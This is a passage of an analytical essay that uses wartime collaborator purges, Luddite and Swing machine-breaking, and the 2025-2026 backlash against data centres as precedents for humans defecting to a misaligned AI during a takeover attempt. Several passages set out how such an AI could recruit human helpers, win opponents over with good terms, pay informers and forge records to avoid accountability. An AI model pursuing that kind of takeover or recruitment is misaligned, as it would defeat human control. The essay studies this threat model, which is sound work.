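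In December 1943, the Dutch government in exile brought back the death penalty, which the country had abolished for ordinary crimes in the nineteenth century. A decree of September 1944 set up lay tribunals to judge anyone whose behaviour would be abhorrent to "every good patriot". As Brants points out, the new rules violated both the Dutch constitution and established principles of criminal law, including the ban on retroactive offences.

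Denmark had no government in exile, and its parliament passed its main law against collaborators only in June 1945, after the Germans had surrendered. The law covered acts since the invasion in April 1940, but it had to make allowances for those before the end of August 1943, because the Danish government had itself cooperated with the Germans until then.

A retroactive law can deter only people who expect it. By the time the Dutch government issued its first decree on punishing collaborators, the Germans and their Dutch helpers had already deported most of the country's Jews. Collaborators could still have expected their countrymen to want revenge, but they had to guess what the penalties would be.

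### Who escaped

Business collaborators were often punished least. In Belgium, supplying goods to the enemy could in theory lead to a death sentence, but most firms had to trade with Germans or close, and nobody could say exactly which dealings were criminal. In May 1945 the government narrowed the offence. *Onverwerkt verleden* (Dhondt and Huyse, 1991) reports that of 52,398 files on economic collaboration, prosecutors closed 38,551 and another 11,819 ended with the suspect's discharge. Only 2,011, or just under 4%, went to court.

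Some critics suspected a tacit agreement to spare industrialists whom the country needed for reconstruction. That is hard to prove, and the legal confusion alone could explain much of the pattern. The public still noticed the difference. When the authorities released a prominent economic collaborator from an internment camp near Bruges, the other prisoners revolted.

Journalists fared worse, because the evidence against them was in print and prosecutors could prepare their cases quickly. A French court sentenced the writer and editor Robert Brasillach to death in January 1945, and a firing squad shot him less than three weeks later. Jon Elster, in *Closing the Books* (2004), a comparative study of how countries deal with past regimes, points out that cases against businesses took longer to prepare and so came to court after tempers had cooled. France still pursued firms' gains, and Bergère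 counts 123,000 citations before the committees that confiscated illicit profits.

The Dutch also went easier on officials who had merely done their jobs. Brants writes that they never came before the special courts, which prosecuted only those who had been more than enthusiastic in helping the Germans. Police officers who had hunted Jews in hiding or betrayed members of the resistance received harsh sentences until the end. Compliers were mostly safe, which seems right, but the distinction between complying and collaborating sometimes favored people in high positions.

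The date of a trial could matter as much as the crime. In 1945 a Dutch court gave a life sentence to the mayor of Wassenaar, a member of the NSB, the Dutch fascist party, although his actions had caused no grave harm. In 1948 the wartime mayor of Amsterdam, who had not been a member, got three years and the mayor of Rotterdam got ten. The Germans had deported most Dutch Jews while such mayors were in office. In 1949 another court gave 15 years to a man who had taken money from Jews to smuggle them to England and then handed them to the Germans, although in 1945 betraying a single person who died as a result could have meant a death sentence.

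Elster attributes such changes partly to anger fading with time. The number of cases was another cause. Dhondt and Huyse show that Belgian military prosecutors sent one file in three to court between September and December 1944, but only one in seven in 1945. The minister of justice told the Senate that the caseload threatened to overwhelm the effort to punish collaborators. The government then let suspects who confessed to less serious offences settle their cases for a sentence of up to five years.

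Inflexible penalties also made judges reluctant to convict. Under a Belgian decree of September 1945, the only sanction for most members of collaborationist groups was the loss of civic rights for life. Judges who thought this far too severe often ruled the facts unproven, even when the chief military prosecutor considered them obvious. In terms of the rule for one person's choice, a large *F* had lowered *k*.

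These gaps are relevant to defectors because the woman with the hosting company looks more like a business collaborator than a fascist journalist. Suppose her chance of punishment after a human victory were 4%, in line with the Belgian referrals, instead of the 50% in the worked case. With the other numbers unchanged, the AI's chance of winning would have to exceed only about 17%, rather than 55%, for her to defect. The true risk for a guilty Belgian firm was probably higher than 4%, since many of the files concerned people who had done nothing very wrong, but she would still have some reason to hope she would escape punishment.

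### Prisons empty within a decade

Most prisoners did not stay in prison long. According to Bergère, France held more than 40,000 people for collaboration at the start of 1945, 20,000 in 1947, 6,000 in 1950 and fewer than 1,000 in 1954. Parliament passed amnesty laws in 1951 and 1953. The second freed most of the remaining prisoners and restored many people's rights.

The Netherlands had arrested between 120,000 and 150,000 people, some of them probably innocent, and quickly found it could not house, feed or try them all. Guards in some camps mistreated and even tortured prisoners. The government released people it called minor cases, then widened the definition of "minor", and had freed more than 100,000 by May 1947. Mass pardons followed from 1948, and some of the people freed had been sentenced to death. By 1964 every Dutch citizen convicted in the purge was out of prison.

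Brants attributes the pardons mainly to the need to rebuild the country, which would have been difficult with so many people locked up or excluded from work. The churches also pleaded for compassion, and former resistance fighters were furious. Belgium never passed a general amnesty, but it reached a similar result through early releases and individual pardons. Norway and Denmark also released most prisoners well before their sentences ended.

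The stigma outlasted the punishment. A Dutch foundation that helped released collaborators noted that many could not find jobs, that neighbours shunned them, and that their children faced discrimination from other children and even teachers. Its director suspected that some of the loudest critics had been neutral during the occupation and now wanted to seem as though they had always opposed it. In *The Politics of Retribution in Europe* (2000), which he edited with István Deák and Jan Gross, the historian Tony Judt describes a related habit across Europe of placing the guilt on the Germans and a few traitors. This account flattered everyone who had simply got on with life.

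Early releases do little to weaken deterrence if nobody expects them. But potential traitors today can read about those releases, and someone considering an AI's offer could reasonably conclude that even a long sentence might end after five years.

### What collaborators heard during the war

Collaborators had plenty of warning that they would be punished, but few details. On 10 May 1941, a year after the German invasion, Queen Wilhelmina declared on the Dutch exile radio station in London that a free Netherlands would have no place for traitors. In later speeches she promised swift and severe retribution. French broadcasters on the BBC also denounced collaborators, and resistance groups printed collaborators' names in underground newspapers or mailed them miniature coffins.

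In August 1942 the American magazine *Life* published a blacklist of French collaborators. It included politicians such as Pierre Laval, who headed the Vichy government that ran France in cooperation with Germany, and entertainers such as the singer Maurice Chevalier. According to the magazine, the underground would kill some of them and others would stand trial after the war. Chevalier's inclusion shows how rough such lists were, since he had sung for French prisoners of war in Germany and soon resumed his career after the liberation.

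Allied governments made more formal threats. In January 1942 nine exile governments and committees, including the Belgian, Dutch, Norwegian and Free French ones, signed a declaration in London promising to punish people who had ordered, committed or taken part in war crimes. The better-known Moscow Declaration of 1943 was a warning to Germans about atrocities. A Belgian factory owner or a Dutch clerk could not have learned from either declaration what would happen to him.

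The execution of Pierre Pucheu, Vichy's former interior minister, was the clearest warning to French officials. Pucheu travelled to North Africa in 1943 with a French general's permission, hoping to join the Allies. De Gaulle's supporters arrested him, and a firing squad shot him in Algiers in March 1944. His execution made the threat of punishment much more believable, but it also suggested to other Vichy officials that changing sides might not save them.

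Belgian collaborators who judged the threat of punishment by their country's record would have badly underestimated it. After the First World War, Belgian courts sentenced some collaborators to death, but the state executed none of them. Wouters and Luyten (2017), in *A Consensus of Differences*, argue that this first round of punishment influenced the laws and court practice of the second. Belgium then executed 242 people in less than six years, after executing 79 in the 110 years before 1940.

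### Whether the warnings changed anyone's conduct

Many people behaved differently as German defeat became likely. In July 1942 the Paris police arrested about 13,000 Jews for the Germans in two days. In August 1944, with Allied armies approaching, the same force went on strike and then joined the uprising against the occupiers. On 5 September 1944, which the Dutch call Mad Tuesday, false reports of imminent liberation sent tens of thousands of NSB members and their families fleeing towards Germany.

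The threats were only part of the reason for this, because a collaborator who thinks the Germans are losing also expects less reward from them and so has a reason to stop helping even if he fears no punishment. In the worked case, a man in 1942 puts the chance of a German victory at 0.8. He collaborates because his expected gain is 80 and his expected loss is 30, with 20 from punishment and 10 from stigma. Doubling the penalty would raise his expected loss to 50, and he would still collaborate. By August 1944 he puts the chance at 0.05, which reduces his expected gain to 5. That is less than the loss from stigma alone, so he stops even if the penalty is zero.

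The timing of the change mostly suggests that people followed the war news. Threats would have had their largest effect when the outcome of the war looked uncertain, which is also when it is hardest to tell what people believed. A fair test would compare similar people at the same point in the war, such as mayors who had been named on a blacklist and mayors who had not. Even that comparison could mislead, because resistance groups did not choose names at random. They presumably picked the worst offenders they knew of, who may have been the least likely to stop. No historian seems to have isolated the effect of the warnings this way.

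Some people committed themselves further as the war turned against Germany. Vichy founded the Milice, a paramilitary force that hunted resisters and Jews, in January 1943. The Germans surrendered at Stalingrad soon afterwards, but the Milice kept recruiting. Nasjonal Samling reached its largest membership, about 43,000, in late 1943. Some of these people may have believed German propaganda, wanted pay and food, or valued the cause. Others had already done enough to expect a firing squad, so a German victory had become their best chance of survival, and threats could only have made them fight harder.

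There is still decent evidence that fear of punishment influenced some choices. People went to considerable trouble in 1944 to acquire a record of resistance, often so late that others mocked them, and such a record was useful mainly because a purge was coming. But someone could help the Resistance and still collaborate. An official who passed it one message a month could keep working for the Germans the rest of the time.

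### What a purge needs

The purges were possible because Allied armies had driven the Germans out, so the comparison only applies to AI takeover attempts that fail. It also fits early defectors poorly, because most collaborators chose after the Germans had conquered their country, when they could see who was in charge. A defector might have to choose before an AI had shown its strength, when she would have less reason to join it but her help could decide the outcome.

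These countries also had courts or could create them. Belgium expanded from 45 court-martial chambers to 105 in the second half of 1945 and had 134 by April 1947, but the trials still took years to finish. A society recovering from an attempted AI takeover might have lost the computer records, communications and public trust that modern courts rely on.

Finally, the authorities had to know whom to arrest. Many collaborators had made this easy by wearing a uniform, joining a party or signing newspaper articles. Someone who defected to an AI would be foolish to do any of these things. Investigators might identify her more reliably from bank transfers and server logs than from a neighbour's report, but only if judges could be sure that the AI had not forged the records.

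## Machine-breaking in industrial Britain as a precedent

People who fear a technology can resist it from the start, whereas courts can try collaborators only after an occupation ends. The best-known example of such resistance is the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817 in the name of Ned Ludd, a probably mythical leader. If resistance like theirs can hold a technology back, an anti-AI backlash might keep AI systems too weak for many people to risk siding with them. The comparison is limited because the Luddites were fighting employers over how they used machines, and the machines themselves had no goals and did not seek human allies.

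### What the Luddites broke

The campaign began in early 1811 among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on hand-worked frames that they usually rented from merchants called hosiers. Knitters had used such frames for about two hundred years, so they were not rebelling against a new invention. According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, they wanted fair piece rates, wages in cash rather than goods, and an end to the hiring of people who had not served an apprenticeship. They also wanted employers to stop making "cut-ups", cheap stockings cut from wide pieces of knitted cloth.

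Knitters in the village of Arnold began by taking the jack-wires out of frames, which stopped the machines without damaging them. They kept the wires in churches to put pressure on the hosiers. When the hosiers didn't give in, a crowd smashed about 60 frames in Arnold on the night of 11 March. A public meeting later that month agreed to restore the old piece rates. After a few more attacks, the area was quiet until the autumn, when trade got worse.

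In November a group attacked the house of a hosier in Bulwell. One of them died in the shooting, but the rest broke in and destroyed all the wide frames, leaving the standard ones untouched. Later groups also broke some standard frames, choosing those whose owners paid low rates or had women working them. Macmillan's *Zooming In* includes a Luddite song in which frames are condemned by "unanimous vote of the Trade". Horn (2005), in *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution*, puts the damage in this first wave at about 1,000 of the region's 25,000 frames.

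Yorkshire's Luddites wanted to get rid of the new shearing frames, which could do their job without them. They were croppers, skilled men who finished woollen cloth by trimming its surface with huge shears. Attacks around Huddersfield began in early 1812 and soon spread to Leeds. Within weeks, nearly all the frames outside the largest mills were out of use, some because their owners had disabled them.

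The big mills were harder to attack. About 300 people wrecked one at Horbury on 9 April, but three days later armed guards at William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds drove off another attack and killed two men. Some croppers then decided to kill mill owners instead. They ambushed and shot one, William Horsfall, who had vowed, according to Executed Today, to ride up to his saddle in Luddite blood.

In Lancashire and Cheshire the main target was the power loom, which threatened cotton weavers, but the attacks overlapped with food riots and radical politics. Many of those who took part had nothing to fear from the looms. After the defenders of a steam-loom factory at Middleton killed five people, a crowd of coal miners came back to complete the attack.

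### Collective bargaining by riot

The historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called much of this "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters worked in scattered cottages and had no strike funds, so ordinary strikes were hard to organise. They were also easy to break, because a hosier could rent a striker's frame to somebody else. Smashing frames put pressure on the hosier by costing him money, and protected the workers' solidarity by keeping strike-breakers from using the frames. Hobsbawm treated attacks on labour-saving machines as a separate kind of protest, and thought they were less common than popularly believed.

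His point about strike-breakers is useful for thinking about defectors. Stigma and punishment are meant to change what a person chooses, but someone who destroys the frame doesn't need to change anybody's mind. The woman with the hosting company could not rent servers to an AI if she had no working servers.

Griffin disputes Hobsbawm's view that workers rioted where unions hardly existed. Cloth workers in Wiltshire had unions and also rioted in 1802. Around Nottingham, knitters in the town relied on union methods and the law much more than knitters in the villages, so a single explanation doesn't fit even one county. Griffin also argues that the word "riot" draws attention away from threatening letters, arson at night and other secret acts.

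The historian E. P. Thompson thought the main grievance was against the government, which was abandoning laws that had protected workers. Parliament repealed the old rules on apprentices in the woollen trades in 1809, despite years of petitions. All this suggests that Hobsbawm's phrase "collective bargaining by riot" fits the Midlands well but Yorkshire badly. A cropper could not protect his job by demanding higher pay, since that would give his employer another reason to buy a shearing frame.

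### Troops and hangings

The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites in 1812, whereas Wellington had begun his campaign against Napoleon's armies in Portugal and Spain in 1808 with fewer than 10,000. In March 1812 the Frame Breaking Act raised the maximum penalty for breaking a frame from 14 years' transportation to death. The poet Lord Byron opposed it in the House of Lords. He had recently visited Nottingham, where Luddites broke forty frames the night before he left, "without resistance and without detection". Attacks in the Midlands were already declining when the Act came into force, so it probably contributed little to the decline.

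In January 1813, a special court at York convicted George Mellor, William Thorpe and Thomas Smith of murdering Horsfall, and the authorities hanged them on the 8th. Executed Today's *1813* records the hanging of another 14 Luddites at York on 16 January, for crimes including the attack on Rawfolds. By Horn's count, British courts hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812 and 1813. The Luddites and the later Swing rioters killed two people between them.

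### Oaths and informers

The York court also convicted six men over a secret oath. Luddite Bicentenary's *12th January 1813* (2013) quotes the judge as saying that two of them had administered an oath that bound people to join a society formed to disturb the peace. In the best-known version, the oath-taker swore never to reveal the members' names, accepted death if he did, and promised to hunt down any traitor. Some historians have suspected that government spies encouraged or invented part of the oath-taking, so it is hard to know how many Luddites took the oath.

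Officials and hosiers in Nottingham raised £2,000 for rewards, an enormous sum to a knitter. Elsewhere, according to the World History Encyclopedia, magistrates paid spies well and offered up to £200 for information. Griffin thinks the Nottingham fund mostly made relations worse. Hobsbawm claims that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite, although plenty of small masters must have known who had broken their frames. His claim is probably too strong, because a Nottingham court transported seven frame-breakers in March 1812, and somebody must have given evidence against them.

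Still, the silence was impressive. Some people kept quiet because they sympathised and others because they feared their neighbours, and we can't tell how much of the silence came from each motive.

Informers broke the silence to save their own lives. Benjamin Walker, who had taken part in the ambush of Horsfall, gave evidence against the other three men. Local tradition holds that he never received the reward and that his neighbours shunned him for the rest of his life. After Luddites attacked John Heathcoat's lace factory at Loughborough in 1816, James Towle was hanged without naming his accomplices. But another man, under arrest for a different crime, talked, and six more attackers were hanged in 1817.

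The Luddites' solidarity therefore held up better against money than against the threat of execution. The authorities also needed only one informer among everyone who knew the secret. But Walker was helping a government that could protect him, whereas someone who informed on her neighbours for an AI would at first have no such protection.

### The Swing riots

Historians have better data on the Swing riots, which spread through the English countryside in 1830. Before threshing machines, farm workers spent the winter beating grain loose with flails, work that could provide up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer workers. The rioters, who sometimes signed their threats "Swing", broke the machines, burned farm buildings and demanded higher wages.

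The first attack came in Kent on 24 August. The court jailed the convicted men for only four days, although it could have transported them for seven years, and workers elsewhere took the sentence as a sign that the machine-breakers were in the right. In one part of Wiltshire, farmers put their own machines outside for the crowd to destroy. Many magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines, until Lord Melbourne, the home secretary, reminded them that the law protected machines like any other property.

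The national government was much harsher than the court in Kent. Griffin cites a count of 1,976 cases nationwide, which led to 19 executions, 644 prison sentences and the transportation of 505 people.

### Measuring the effect of a machine

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They located machines by searching almost 119,000 newspaper issues for advertisements, such as those for farms with a thresher, and by reading official farm surveys. They compared these locations with records of more than 3,000 incidents across 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with at least one. Each extra machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 more incidents, after adjustment for factors such as population density.

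That comparison could mislead because farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would make the machines' effect on riots look smaller than it was. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type, which should have affected where farmers bought machines but had no other connection with riots. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew more wheat on light soils than on heavy clay.

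After adjustments, a parish with entirely heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than one with no heavy soil. If soil affected riots only through machines, each machine caused 0.218 ÷ 0.034, or about 6.4 riots. Caprettini and Voth's estimates range from 6.4 to 6.6.

The figure of 6.4 riots is easy to misread as the effect of a single machine, because most machines left no trace in the sources. Crowds attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but published advertisements had mentioned a thresher in only 36 of them (about 11%). If the sources recorded roughly one machine in nine everywhere, each recorded machine would stand for about nine real ones, and the effect of each real machine would be closer to 0.7 riots. This correction is rough, but the result is much more plausible.

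The method also fails if wheat-growing parishes were more prone to riots for some other reason. For example, wheat farms may have needed many workers at harvest and few in winter, even without machines. Caprettini and Voth show that heavy-soil and light-soil parishes were similar in poor relief, population density and earlier unrest. The similarity in earlier unrest is only modest reassurance, because they found fewer than 700 earlier incidents in seven decades. Even so, the evidence that machines contributed to the riots is good.

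Threshing machines alone were not enough to cause riots. Voth told the American Economic Association that the riots were like a wildfire, which needs a dry forest as well as a match. Nearly three-quarters of the parishes with a recorded machine had no riot, and Griffin notes that some districts had used threshers for decades before anyone attacked them.

The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, where workers could look for other jobs. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land where poor families had kept animals. Both findings are less certain than the main result because they don't use the soil method.

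### Whether the riots slowed adoption

In an earlier version of the paper, circulated in 2017, Voth and Caprettini reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed "for decades" in areas affected by the riots. They dropped this claim from the published article, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

Historians agree that threshing machines were slow to return but differ on how long it took. Griffin writes that many districts did not use them widely again until the early 1840s, while Horn says that in most of southern England they did not return in similar numbers for at least a generation. Farmers who tried to replace broken machines sometimes had their property set on fire.

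However, many farmers may not have wanted threshing machines much. The radical journalist William Cobbett argued after the riots that the machines were not profitable. Farmers paid local taxes to support the unemployed, so a farmer who replaced his workers with a machine might end up paying for both. Hobsbawm thought the labourers' attacks were probably the most effective machine-breaking of all, but he admitted that nobody could tell how much of the delay in adopting the machines was due to the attacks and how much to reluctant employers.

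Riots in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 also kept spinning jennies, which spun several threads at once, out of general use there until the late 1780s. Attacks in Wiltshire in 1802 delayed gig mills, which raised the nap on cloth, until after 1815.

### When resistance worked

These cases suggest that for resistance to delay a technology, its target must be local and breakable, the losses must be shared widely enough that neighbours help the resisters or at least keep quiet, and the authorities must be unwilling to defend the owners. These conditions are this reference's own reading of a few cases, and other historians might choose different ones.

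| Case | Target | Shared losses | Authorities | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiltshire gig mills, 1802 | Known mills, some with armed guards | Skilled workers, with sympathy from small masters | Supported the owners but could not find the main culprits | More than ten years |
| Yorkshire shearing frames, 1812 | Easy to break in small workshops, hard in large mills | Mainly croppers, with local sympathy | Sent troops and hanged 17 men | Short |
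| Lancashire power looms, 1812 and 1826 | Factories | Weavers, with help from other trades | Sent troops | No clear delay |
| Threshing machines, 1830 | Isolated farms | Farm workers and some small farmers | Often gave way locally, then punished severely | About ten years or more |

The threshing machines fit best. The Wiltshire case shows that the third condition is not strictly necessary, since an owner may be little better off when the authorities fail to find the culprits than when they don't look for them.

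Horn's comparison with France supports the view that the state mattered. In the 1780s, metalworkers in Saint-Étienne drove out two men from Liège who had introduced a faster way to make musket barrels, and the town government took the workers' side. After the Revolution began in 1789, fear of popular violence discouraged French manufacturers from introducing machines. In England, a mob destroyed James Hargreaves's first spinning jenny in 1767. He later set up again in Nottinghamshire, even though the county was famous for industrial riots. Horn argues that English manufacturers took such risks because they expected the state to back them.

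Hargreaves's move also shows that a local victory may achieve little. Wiltshire's workers delayed the machines in their own county, but the woollen industry was shifting to Yorkshire anyway. A data centre is at least as fixed in place as a mill, so today's opposition to data centres is a reasonable test of the three conditions. But an AI model can be in many data centres at once, so breaking one data centre would not remove the model.

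### Did the Luddites fail?

In Yorkshire the shearing frames came back, and within a few years the croppers' trade was disappearing. Parliament also moved further from what the Luddites wanted. In 1814 it repealed the remaining apprenticeship laws and ended local officials' power to set wages.

In the Midlands, by contrast, the knitters won higher piece rates and briefly stopped the production of cut-ups. They had never tried to abolish the stocking frame, so its survival doesn't show that they lost. Hobsbawm argues that we should judge such workers by whether they prevented pay cuts. This standard is low but fair for people who could not legally form a union. By this standard the knitters had some success, although men died for it and it didn't last.

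The knitters' success is less encouraging as a precedent for resisting a misaligned AI. Higher piece rates quietened Nottinghamshire for months because the quarrel was over terms. If people oppose AI mainly because of what it does to their jobs, an AI that offered them good terms might win many of them over. Stocking frames could not do this for themselves, so the hosiers had to raise wages, pay informers and work out which opponents were short of money. A capable AI could do all of this without human help.

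## The anti-AI backlash of 2025 and 2026

Most of the Americans who organised against AI in 2025 and 2026 wanted to keep a data centre out of their town. Data centres, the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models, use a lot of electricity and often a lot of water. Smaller groups marched because they feared that AI would take their jobs or kill everybody. These people were angry about different things, and only some of that anger would make them refuse to help an AI that asked.

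### How the campaigns spread

Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces the movement largely to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from a facility owned by Elon Musk's xAI. Electricity bills soon made data centres an election issue. Associated Press' *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) reports that Georgia voters removed two Republicans from the state's utility commission in November 2025, after six increases in their bills in two years.

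News stories about the backlash often mention the 75 data centre projects, worth $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March 2026. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, reported these figures in *Q1 2026* (2026), and they roughly match the total for all of 2025. But they include projects that only fell behind schedule, so much of the $130 billion may still be spent. The tracking company Cleanview, cited in The National's *Rage against the machines* (2026), had counted at least 64 cancelled projects by late October, with about 2,800 still in development.

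The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in early 2026, according to Fortune (2026). State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) reports that New York later became the first state to impose a moratorium on the largest data centres. Amsterdam has banned new data centres until at least 2030.

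On 18 July, opponents of data centers held 142 protests in 42 states, which Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026) describes as the first nationwide effort of its kind. The organiser was HumansFirst, a group co-founded by a former leader of the Tea Party, the right-wing populist movement that emerged in 2009. A month earlier, HumansFirst had rallies planned in at least 13 places, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026), so the idea spread quickly. However, the number of protests doesn't measure turnout.

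Groups that fear AI itself have drawn far fewer people. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* reports that about 60 people attended one 2025 protest by PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) describes a July 2026 march through San Francisco from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's. The marchers wanted the head of every major AI company to promise to pause development if all the others credibly did the same. Sloan writes that he would not have joined a march simply against AI.

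### Why the polls disagree

The commonly quoted figure that 70% of Americans oppose a data centre in their area comes from Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Gallup asked the question between 2 and 18 March 2026 and published the results in May. The exact figure was 71%, including 48% strongly opposed. When Gallup asked about a nuclear power plant in the same words, only 53% were opposed.

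Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found much less opposition at about the same time, with 49% opposing new data centres in their area in a survey ending in March. Other pollsters asked slightly different questions. Pew asked whether people would be comfortable with a new data centre nearby (Fox 2 Detroit, *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026), and CNN asked whether the growing number of data centres made people more concerned or more excited (ynet, *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI*). NBC polled only people who voted in November, and Nazzaro and Frazin report the result in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

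| Pollster, 2026 | Response | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | Oppose a data centre for AI in their area | 71% |
| Annenberg, survey ending in March | Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% |
| Annenberg, June–July | The same | 61% |
| Pew | Not comfortable with a new data centre in their area | about 60% |
| CNN, September | More concerned than excited about the growing number | almost 90% |
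| NBC, November | Oppose a new data centre in their community | 76% |

The 22-point gap between Gallup and Annenberg in March is too large to be explained by people changing their minds between the two surveys. Gallup's question mentioned AI, which may have reminded people of other reasons to dislike the project. It also offered four answers, from strongly favour to strongly oppose, with no neutral option, and only 3% of people gave no opinion. Polls that offer a neutral answer usually find less opposition, because people without a firm view can choose it. CNN's figure is the highest, probably because people can worry about data centres and still accept one.

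The 12-point increase Annenberg found in four months is better evidence of a change in opinion than any comparison between pollsters. It's still hard to say whether true opposition in March was closer to half or to three-quarters. According to Fortune, only 8% of opponents have a data centre nearby, so many of the rest are reacting to something they have read or heard.

### Companies, buildings, jobs and AI itself

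People who oppose data centres mostly object to the effects of the buildings rather than to AI. In April, Gallup asked opponents to explain their view in their own words. Half mentioned resource use, with 18% naming water and 18% naming energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, about one in five mentioned the local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher bills. Most of the remaining answers were worries about AI. Many of these people would presumably object just as much to another industrial site, such as a steelworks, that used the same amount of water.

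A second target is the companies and their owners. HumansFirst attacks the "unaccountable" expansion of data centres, and many Democrats campaigned in 2026 against the political influence of technology billionaires. This anger overlaps with anger about the data centres themselves, because a family that pays more for electricity may blame the company that needs so much of it. But a company that paid for its own electricity could still be unpopular for its wealth and influence.

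Job loss is a third target. In June 2025, a Belgian union of animation workers led a protest at the Annecy animation festival in France, with support from more than 20 other European unions in media and entertainment. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stand for voters' fear of losing their livelihoods. That may be true of some voters, but few of Gallup's respondents gave this fear as their reason.

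The anger most relevant to defectors comes from people who treat AI as a possible enemy. They seem to be a minority of active opponents, although more than a quarter of the voters in Jain's survey expected AI to cause human extinction.

Disputes over AI in schools don't fit these categories well, because they are mostly about cheating and whether students still learn to think. In 2025 a student at Northeastern University asked for a partial tuition refund after finding that a professor had used ChatGPT to prepare his teaching materials, and the university refused. The same year, the American Federation of Teachers, a large union, accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for an academy to train teachers in using AI, though teachers may complain about chatbots in the classroom.

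### What gets people to act

Pollsters have mostly asked why people hold an opinion, not what made them go to a meeting or a march. In Gallup's data, 78% of people who worry about the quality of the environment oppose a local data centre, compared with 52% of those who don't. The gap is smaller for worry about the supply and price of energy, at 73% against 65%. These differences may indicate what moves people to act, but they measure only opposition, and many people who oppose a data centre do nothing about it.

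People's actions suggest that local harms motivate them more than fear of AI does. Hundreds of groups fight data centres, and citizens rather than elected officials started more than half of the November ballot measures, according to Mother Jones. By contrast, most voters in Jain's survey who expected extinction did not name AI among their top two issues.

This comparison is a little unfair to people who fear extinction, because they have no equivalent of the planning meeting where opponents of a data centre can object and may well win. Strong fear of AI may therefore produce little action until people have a practical way to act on it.

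### The midterm elections

On 3 November 2026, voters decided dozens of local measures to restrict data centres. Ballotpedia and CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The polling firm Redbud Consulting counted 47 in 12 states, according to Associated Press' *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026). Voters approved 44 of the 45 for which Redbud had complete results. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents. Some measures were outright bans, while others only advised officials to act. Arkansas and North Dakota had further votes scheduled for December, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

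Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, add up 265,967 votes on these measures and find that 77% were for restrictions. This is almost the same as the 76% in NBC's national poll, although we might expect residents to be unusually hostile in places where opponents had already managed to get a vote.

The elections for higher office are harder to interpret. Democrats who had promised to restrict data centres won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. Data Center Watch found that 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported stronger rules or restrictions, and that 12 supported bans or moratoriums. But Democrats did well across the country, and Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology policy group, called the election a referendum on Donald Trump and the economy.

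In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Journalists could therefore report either that more than half of voters cared a great deal or that about a quarter did. The Associated Press's poll also found that about a quarter called the issue crucial, far fewer than said the same about corruption or the cost of living. Voters can call any number of issues crucial, which helps explain why so few people in Jain's survey put AI in their top two.

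The AI industry spent heavily on the midterm elections through groups that can raise unlimited money as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes the two main networks. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and spent at least $54 million. Public First wants stricter rules and spent more than $63 million, some of it from Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei. Musk spent at least $445 million, but he was backing Republicans generally.

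A larger share of Leading the Future's candidates won (41 of 48, compared with 10 of Public First's 17), but many of them were going to win anyway. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's calculation that AI groups had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that in competitive races, most of the money from AI and cryptocurrency groups went to candidates who lost. On the other side, Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a congressional primary, but he lost.

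Both networks promote AI and are funded by AI money, so voters who dislike AI companies could easily end up helping one company by opposing another.

### Threats and violence

Just before 1 a.m. on 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor, while he and his eight-year-old son slept. The attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier, a city commission had approved rezoning for a $500 million data centre that Gibson supported. The police had made no arrest by October, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026).

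On 10 April, somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and set fire to the gate. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, of the attack, and say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill the people inside. Investigators found a document calling for the killing of AI executives and investors, and writings warning of human extinction. He has pleaded not guilty. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July that details about his mental health had emerged in court.

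Neither attack killed anyone. According to Exame, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, classed both as terrorism but found no coordinated campaign or links between the attackers.

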